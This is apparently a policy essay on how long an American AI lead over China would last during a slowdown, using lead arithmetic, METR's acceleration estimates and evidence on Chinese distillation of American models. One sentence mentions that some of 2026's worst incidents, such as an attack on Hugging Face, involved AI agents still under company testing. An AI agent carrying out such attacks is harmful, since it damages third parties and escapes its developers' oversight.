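Under Plan A, in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, from 2030 to 2040. The plan depends on verification rather than on the American lead. All AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the frontier. If both sides slow to the same speed, v − s is zero and even a one-week lead never runs out. Larsen told Axios, in *First look* (2026), that development should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

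Greenblatt's ten years and the ten years in *AI 2040* aren't independent, since Greenblatt co-wrote the scenario. Lifland, another co-author, also thinks that getting the risk very low would take many years, far longer than the American lead. He doubts that AI help with safety research will shorten this to a year or two. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China. If that failed, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing to China, which would use up nearly all of the lead.

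Amodei and Lifland therefore disagree mainly about how hard alignment is. They could accept the same estimate of the Chinese lag and still differ by many years on how much time is enough.

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, objects to budgeting the lead in months. He argues that America's real advantage is having about nine times China's computing power, which a slowdown doesn't use up. As AI does more of the research, a country with more computing power has more AI researchers and can run more experiments at once. A leader that had let its rival catch up could then pull ahead again.

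Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its computing power while American companies can't. If four American companies split the nine parts equally, each would have only a little more than twice as much as a single Chinese project. That would still be an advantage, but a much smaller one for regaining a lost lead.

### A month is not a fixed amount of progress

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers well-specified tasks. Bot Mutiny reports that METR would not be surprised if the multiple were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3.

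The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the ECI. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), so the past year brought nearly two years of progress at the earlier rate. Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. With all developers' models included, the figure is 1.4. METR's possible explanations for this lower figure are that earlier Anthropic scores were too low or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

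Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic, which had the right to redact the report, removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to help from AI, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further speed-up over the next year.

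A six-month lead is a much larger gap in capability when progress is faster. At scaling01's doubling time of about four months, the length of programming task that models can complete grows by a factor of 2^(6/4), or about 2.8, in six months. If progress were twice as fast, the doubling time would be two months and task length would grow by a factor of 2³, or 8.

| Speed compared with the earlier pace | Doubling time | Leader's task length compared with a follower six months behind |
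|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 months | 2.8 times |
| 1.4 (all developers) | 2.9 months | 4.3 times |
| 2 (METR's estimate for Anthropic) | 2 months | 8 times |
| 3 | 1.3 months | 23 times |

If the follower's best model could handle ten-hour tasks, the leader's could handle 28-hour tasks in the first case and 80-hour tasks in the third. These numbers are illustrative because the four-month figure dates from July 2026 and may already include some of the acceleration.

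Faster progress also means that a company gives up more with each month of delay. If it pauses for a 30-day test, it forgoes a 19% increase in task length if the doubling time is four months, and a 41% increase if it is two.

The company doesn't necessarily get twice as much safety work in return. Lorica points out that much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, but the answers to some of the hardest safety questions, such as whether a model really has the aims its developers intended, are hard to check. AI may therefore speed up work on capabilities more than work on safety. If so, the same six-month lead allows less safety work for each advance in capabilities than it did in 2025.

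A company that now moves twice as fast as before would be running at half speed if it returned to its earlier pace. If Chinese developers have sped up as much as Anthropic has, a six-month lead would last 12 months at half speed, or the company could slow down for six months and keep three months of its lead. If Chinese developers are still moving at the earlier pace, v is 0.5, and the American company could return to its old speed indefinitely without its lead shrinking.

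## Would the lead survive an American slowdown?

The lead would probably last longer than the measured lag alone suggests. Chinese developers get part of their progress from American models and would lose some of it if American companies slowed down. Nobody has measured how large that part is, but with American companies at half speed, a six-month lead would last 12 months if it were zero and 20 months if it were 40%.

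tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, argue that people planning a slowdown should ask what the gap would look like during one. Raschka's figure of 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro comes from a time when American companies were releasing models quickly, so it can't show what would happen if those companies slowed down together and China had agreed to nothing.

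### Which parts depend on American companies

tilmanr and Schaeffer divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part (computing power, talent and data from China) and a US-derived part. The second includes smuggled chips, distillation, espionage, returning staff and help from American models. It also includes reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise, which Chinese companies buy. The two writers single out distillation because it may matter a lot and is comparatively easy to fix.

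Only some of the US-derived part would slow if American companies did. The table adds rented chips to their list and shows how a slowdown would likely affect each item.

| Source of Chinese capability | Kind | If American companies slow down |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic chips, talent and data | Homegrown | Continues |
| Smuggled chips, chips rented abroad | US-derived | Continues unless governments tighten controls |
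| Returning staff, espionage | US-derived | Continues, with fewer new methods to pass on |
| Distillation | US-derived | Continues until Chinese models match the best model they can reach |
| Bought practice tasks | US-derived | Slows as American companies order fewer new ones |
| Help from American models in research | US-derived | Continues, but stops improving as fast |

China's access to chips is the most important thing that wouldn't slow down. In *AI and the American Dream*, testimony to a US Senate committee, Feith (2026) cites an estimate that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025. That would be about a third of the country's computing power, though the estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million chips. Chinese companies also rent chips in data centres abroad. Neither the smuggling nor the renting would change if Anthropic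 trained its next model more slowly.

China's own chips are a weak substitute so far. Feith, who argues for tighter export controls, cites a forecast that Huawei will produce only 1% to 2% as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* forecasts that SMIC, China's main chipmaker, will still be catching up in 2027 and 2028, and that China will need some smuggled chips and wafers to keep pace. So the speed of Chinese progress depends on American export policy as well as on how fast American companies move. In the worse of Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028, Chinese companies catch up because Washington doesn't close off their access to American computing power.

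### How copying changes the arithmetic

A lead of L months lasts L ÷ (v − s) months, where s is the leader's speed and v is the follower's. So far v has been a fixed number. Suppose instead that Chinese developers now move as fast as American ones, and that a share c of their progress is copied and speeds up or slows down with the leader. Then

v = (1 − c) + c × s

If c is 0.4 and the leader drops to half speed, the follower's speed is 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8. A six-month lead then lasts 6 ÷ (0.8 − 0.5) = 20 months. In that time the leader makes the progress it would normally make in 10 months, so it gains 10 extra months for safety work.

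Substituting this v into the formula gives a simple result:

extra months for safety = lead ÷ homegrown share

Under this assumption, the extra time gained depends on how much of its progress the follower makes on its own, not on the leader's speed. A full stop and a mild slowdown therefore gain the same amount of time.

| Copied share | Extra months from a six-month lead | How long the lead lasts at half speed |
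|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 12 months |
| 20% | 7.5 | 15 months |
| 40% | 10 | 20 months |
| 60% | 15 | 30 months |
| 80% | 30 | 60 months |

The assumption is probably too favorable to the leader, because distillation requires a stronger model but not a new one. If American companies stopped training but kept selling their current models, Chinese developers could keep learning from those models until they caught up. If copying initially accounts for 40% of Chinese developers' speed, and its contribution shrinks in proportion to the remaining gap, a six-month lead lasts about eight months, instead of ten, when American companies stop completely. It lasts about 24 months when they slow to half speed. Chinese developers would still pass them then, because their speed without copying is 0.6, compared with the American companies' 0.5.

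*America First* points out that American companies could release new capabilities more slowly without slowing their internal progress as much. That would cut off the copying and preserve or even extend the lead. But it wouldn't give safety researchers more time before the next internal model, and some of the worst incidents of 2026, such as the attack on Hugging Face, involved AI agents that a company was still testing.

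An American slowdown could also speed up Chinese progress. Researchers who want to work on the strongest models might leave American companies, and customers might switch to Chinese models once these were cheaper and nearly as good. If this raised the Chinese speed to 1.1, a six-month lead would last only ten months with American developers at half speed, and would leave five months for safety.

Gaining customers would probably help Chinese developers only slowly. Moonshot already lacked the computing power to serve everyone who wanted Kimi K3. More customers would bring it money, but until it could spend that money on chips, serving them would take computing power away from its researchers. Talent could matter more. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Early-career researchers at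 OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for prices. If a slowdown didn't affect salaries, researchers would still have that reason to stay, though some also move for the chance to work at the frontier.

Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if another state can steal a model's weights or copy its secret methods overnight. He thinks American companies are not on track to secure themselves against theft by a state and would probably need help. He sees this as a reason for pacing, which would give them time to improve their security. But if they slowed down without improving it, they could lose the whole lead to theft at once.

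### Keeping up with a tenth of the computing power

In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined. Epoch AI considers three ways in which such companies could stay close to the frontier anyway:

1. They could invent better methods faster than their richer rivals.
2. They could reproduce their rivals' inventions.
3. They could train on the outputs of their rivals' models.

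Only the first could take them past the leader. The other two would dry up if the leader had nothing new to copy.

Epoch AI doubts that poorer companies invent faster. Testing an idea takes a lot of computing power, and AI companies use most of theirs for experiments. OpenAI and Google developed several of the most important advances, including the transformer (the design behind nearly all current language models) and reasoning models.

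Scarcity does push companies towards efficiency. Fortune (2026) reports that Moonshot had to concentrate on fundamental research because, in the words of its president, Yutong Zhang, "we didn't have the luxury to simply scale up compute". One result was MuonClip, described in Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025). MuonClip is an optimizer, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training. An earlier optimizer, Muon, let models learn more from each token but could make training unstable. Moonshot added a correction for the instability and trained K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens without any sudden jumps in error.

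Chinese companies also learn from one another, and an American slowdown wouldn't interrupt that. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* reports that in K3.1 Pro, Moonshot replaced 24 of K3's 93 attention layers with a design from DeepSeek. Attention layers relate each token to earlier ones, and the new layers use up to 2,048 selected positions in a text instead of all of it.

Reproducing a rival's invention can be quick. A small group of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release, with little public information. Several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first. But even a company that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it. Rich companies can also copy poorer ones, especially those that publish their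 weights.

The most convincing explanation, according to Epoch AI, is distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs. Epoch tentatively estimates that distillation lets a company reach similar broad abilities with several times less computing power, but probably not ten times less. One piece of evidence is Olmo 3, an open model that beat the best open models of its size with a sixth as many training tokens. Its developers also used other methods, so distillation accounts for at most a sixfold saving there.

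The amount of data hardly seems to be an obstacle. Researchers have distilled DeepSeek's R1 with about 4 billion tokens, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude. The size of the student model matters more. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, R1 scored 71.5%, a student with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%. So a company that wants to distil a frontier model into something nearly as good still has to train a large model of its own.

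Distillation also doesn't replace reinforcement learning. DeepSeek trained one version of R1, called R1-Zero, with reinforcement learning alone and no worked examples to imitate, so Chinese developers have a way to teach reasoning without American outputs. The method is less efficient, and R1-Zero's answers were harder to read.

Interconnected expects that losing access to American models would be a "temporary setback" for the companies that rely on them. It expects independent companies to suffer most, since ByteDance and other large technology companies have plenty of their own data. If this is right, the end of distillation would set Chinese developers back once but not slow them permanently. A one-off setback of four months would extend a six-month lead to ten months, the same as a copied share of 40% would. A 12-month lead would grow to 16 months with the setback and 20 with the copied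 share.

Parrack's figures give another estimate of the homegrown part. He thinks a leading American company has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast if both had equally good models. The Chinese company would then move at 53% of American speed (1 ÷ 1.9). If Chinese developers keep up with the full American pace today, the remaining 47% of their pace must come from being behind, and a six-month lead would give American developers more than 11 months for safety.

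But Chinese developers may not be keeping up with American ones. Moonshot may have progressed at only 55% of Anthropic's speed, based on scaling01's trend lines. If so, nearly all its progress would have come from its own research, and an American slowdown would have little effect on it. The 1.9 figure is also a rough guess.

A country can build one competitive model with less total computing power than its rival. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) compares computing power to production lines: a manufacturer with fewer lines can still make a flagship product, but it can't make as many units or try as many new products. RAND puts the American advantage in computing power at about ten to one, although the shares in its own chart, 77% and 12%, make it closer to six to one. It also predicted that China would match American models in 2025, which didn't happen on Epoch AI's index.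 The comparison suggests that during an American slowdown, China could catch up by concentrating its chips on a single model, but would have fewer experiments to guide it once it was ahead.

### How much of Kimi K3 did Moonshot copy?

Published views on how much Chinese progress depends on distilling American models range from most of it to very little. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) calls distillation the "critical core" of how six Chinese companies develop models, and reports that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train K3. Interconnects judges that unauthorised distillation contributed "at most to a relatively small degree". Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, told The Information that K3 challenges the perception that Chinese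 models advance simply by learning from American ones.

The agencies infer the importance of distillation from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which involved billions of tokens. The campaigns show that the companies found distillation worthwhile, but it cost less than the alternatives. Mowshowitz's *On Kimi K3* observes that Moonshot would do it even if it helped only a little. The advisory also lists GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 about seven months after R1, so it could have contributed only to later versions.

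The timing also limits how much Moonshot could have used Fable 5 to train K3. Fable 5 came out only 37 days before K3, and K3's training data reportedly ends in early 2026. Moonshot could have used Fable 5's outputs in the last stages of training, but it is very unlikely to have used them to build the base model. It could have used outputs from older Claude and GPT models earlier in training.

*On Kimi K3* reports Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that K3's pretraining was about eight months behind the American frontier, roughly halfway between Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.5. Mowshowitz's median guess was that the model as a whole was six months behind, with post-training closer to the frontier, partly because of distillation. On these guesses, everything Moonshot did after pretraining narrowed the gap by about two months, and distillation accounts for only part of that. The guesses leave out anything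 Moonshot may have copied into the base model.

Much of K3's improvement can be explained more simply by its size and efficiency. K3 is nearly three times the size of K2, which had one trillion parameters. Moonshot, its developer, reports that a new architecture and better training methods and data made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as K2 at turning computing power into capability, though some of the better data may be American.

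Soon after K3 was announced, the independent researcher Gavin Leech posted a rough estimate of how much of its capability came from each source. *America First* takes such estimates as a reason to think that a slowdown by American developers alone could slow open models everywhere. But its author doesn't know how confident Leech is in the numbers, and calls the whole argument speculation without much empirical basis.

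Even with perfect information, there might be no single correct way to divide the credit. Suppose distilled data doubles what Moonshot gets from its computing power, and a better architecture doubles it again. Removing either one halves the result, so either could be given half the credit or more, depending on which is removed first. It would be more useful to train the same model twice, with and without American outputs, and measure how many months apart the results are. Moonshot could do this, but outsiders would have to guess which data to leave out.

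Fedasiuk (2026) concludes in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* that stopping the campaigns "will slow, not stop, Chinese progress". He credits R1's gain in efficiency mainly to a change in reinforcement learning, and counts Moonshot's work on swarms of cooperating agents as homegrown. The evidence supports his view better than either extreme, since it fits a copied share well above zero but below one half. A share in that range would turn a six-month lead into somewhere between six and 12 months for safety work.

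### Following is easier than leading

Matching a known result is easier than getting it first, even without distillation. A follower knows that the goal is reachable. Epoch AI calls this a "four minute mile" effect, after the running barrier that others soon broke once one runner had. The follower can also skip many of the experiments that failed and study the finished product for hints about how its maker built it.

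A leader has to choose among directions without knowing which will work. OpenAI had to discover that long reasoning could greatly improve a model before DeepSeek could decide to put its effort there. Mowshowitz thinks Chinese developers have chosen to be fast followers, and that switching to leading would be difficult, expensive and slow even if American companies paused completely.

A steady lag doesn't show whether the follower would overtake a leader that stopped. Epoch AI found an average lag of seven months. A follower would show that lag if it worked independently at the leader's speed but started seven months late, or if it copied everything the leader did with a seven-month delay. If the leader stopped, the independent follower would take the lead after seven months, but the copier never would.

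American progress sped up when reasoning models arrived, and Chinese progress sped up soon afterwards, which is some evidence that Chinese developers depend on American discoveries. It's less clear that they would slow down if the Americans did. Once DeepSeek knew how to train reasoning models, it could keep improving them without further American discoveries. During an American slowdown, Chinese developers would have to find the next comparably important idea themselves, but such ideas are rare, and they might get through a year without needing one.

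As AI does more of the research, the advantage could shift towards whoever has the best models and the most chips to run them on. Epoch AI expects this to help the frontier companies, which could then pull further ahead even if the gap in computing power stayed the same. But in a slowdown, a company would hold back on using its models for research. Chinese companies already use American models in their own work. The NSA, CISA and FBI report that MiniMax wrote and refined code with Anthropic's Claude Code.

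### What would tell the cases apart

The best evidence would come from a long period in which American companies released nothing new. If Chinese models kept improving at the same rate, most of their progress would be homegrown. If they slowed as they approached the best American model on sale, copying would be the better explanation.

The withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June 2026 was no such test, because it lasted less than three weeks and left all the other American models on sale. Anthropic also kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public, yet Z.ai's GLM-5.3 matched its ability to build complete attacks. This is weaker evidence of homegrown progress than it first appears, because Z.ai could still use other American models. The agencies report that by mid-2026 Z.ai had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5, which is slightly ahead of GLM-5.3 on Epoch AI's cyber index. The case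 therefore shows that one company's restraint doesn't stop others from learning from its competitors' models, but it is little evidence of what Z.ai could have done without any American models.

Copying should help least with skills that American companies refuse to sell. K3's weakness in hacking fits this prediction, but its result in computational biology doesn't. *On Kimi K3* reports that K3 beat the Claude Opus model tested and GPT-5.5 on GeneBench-Pro, a benchmark of judgement in long and ambiguous biology problems. It also reports that Fable 5 refused most of the questions, so Moonshot is very unlikely to have learned this skill from Fable 5's answers to such questions. Moonshot may have learned some of it from other models, or from general reasoning that carries over to biology.

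A real test would take more than six months. On scaling01's trend line, Moonshot gains about seven ECI points in six months. If 40% of that gain came from American models and stopped at once, Moonshot would gain about four. The three-point difference is roughly as wide as Epoch AI's 90% interval for a single model, Kimi K2.6, so six months would barely separate the two cases. After a year, the difference would be more than five points. But by then, a leader that had started six months ahead and stopped completely would have lost its lead if Chinese progress were homegrown.
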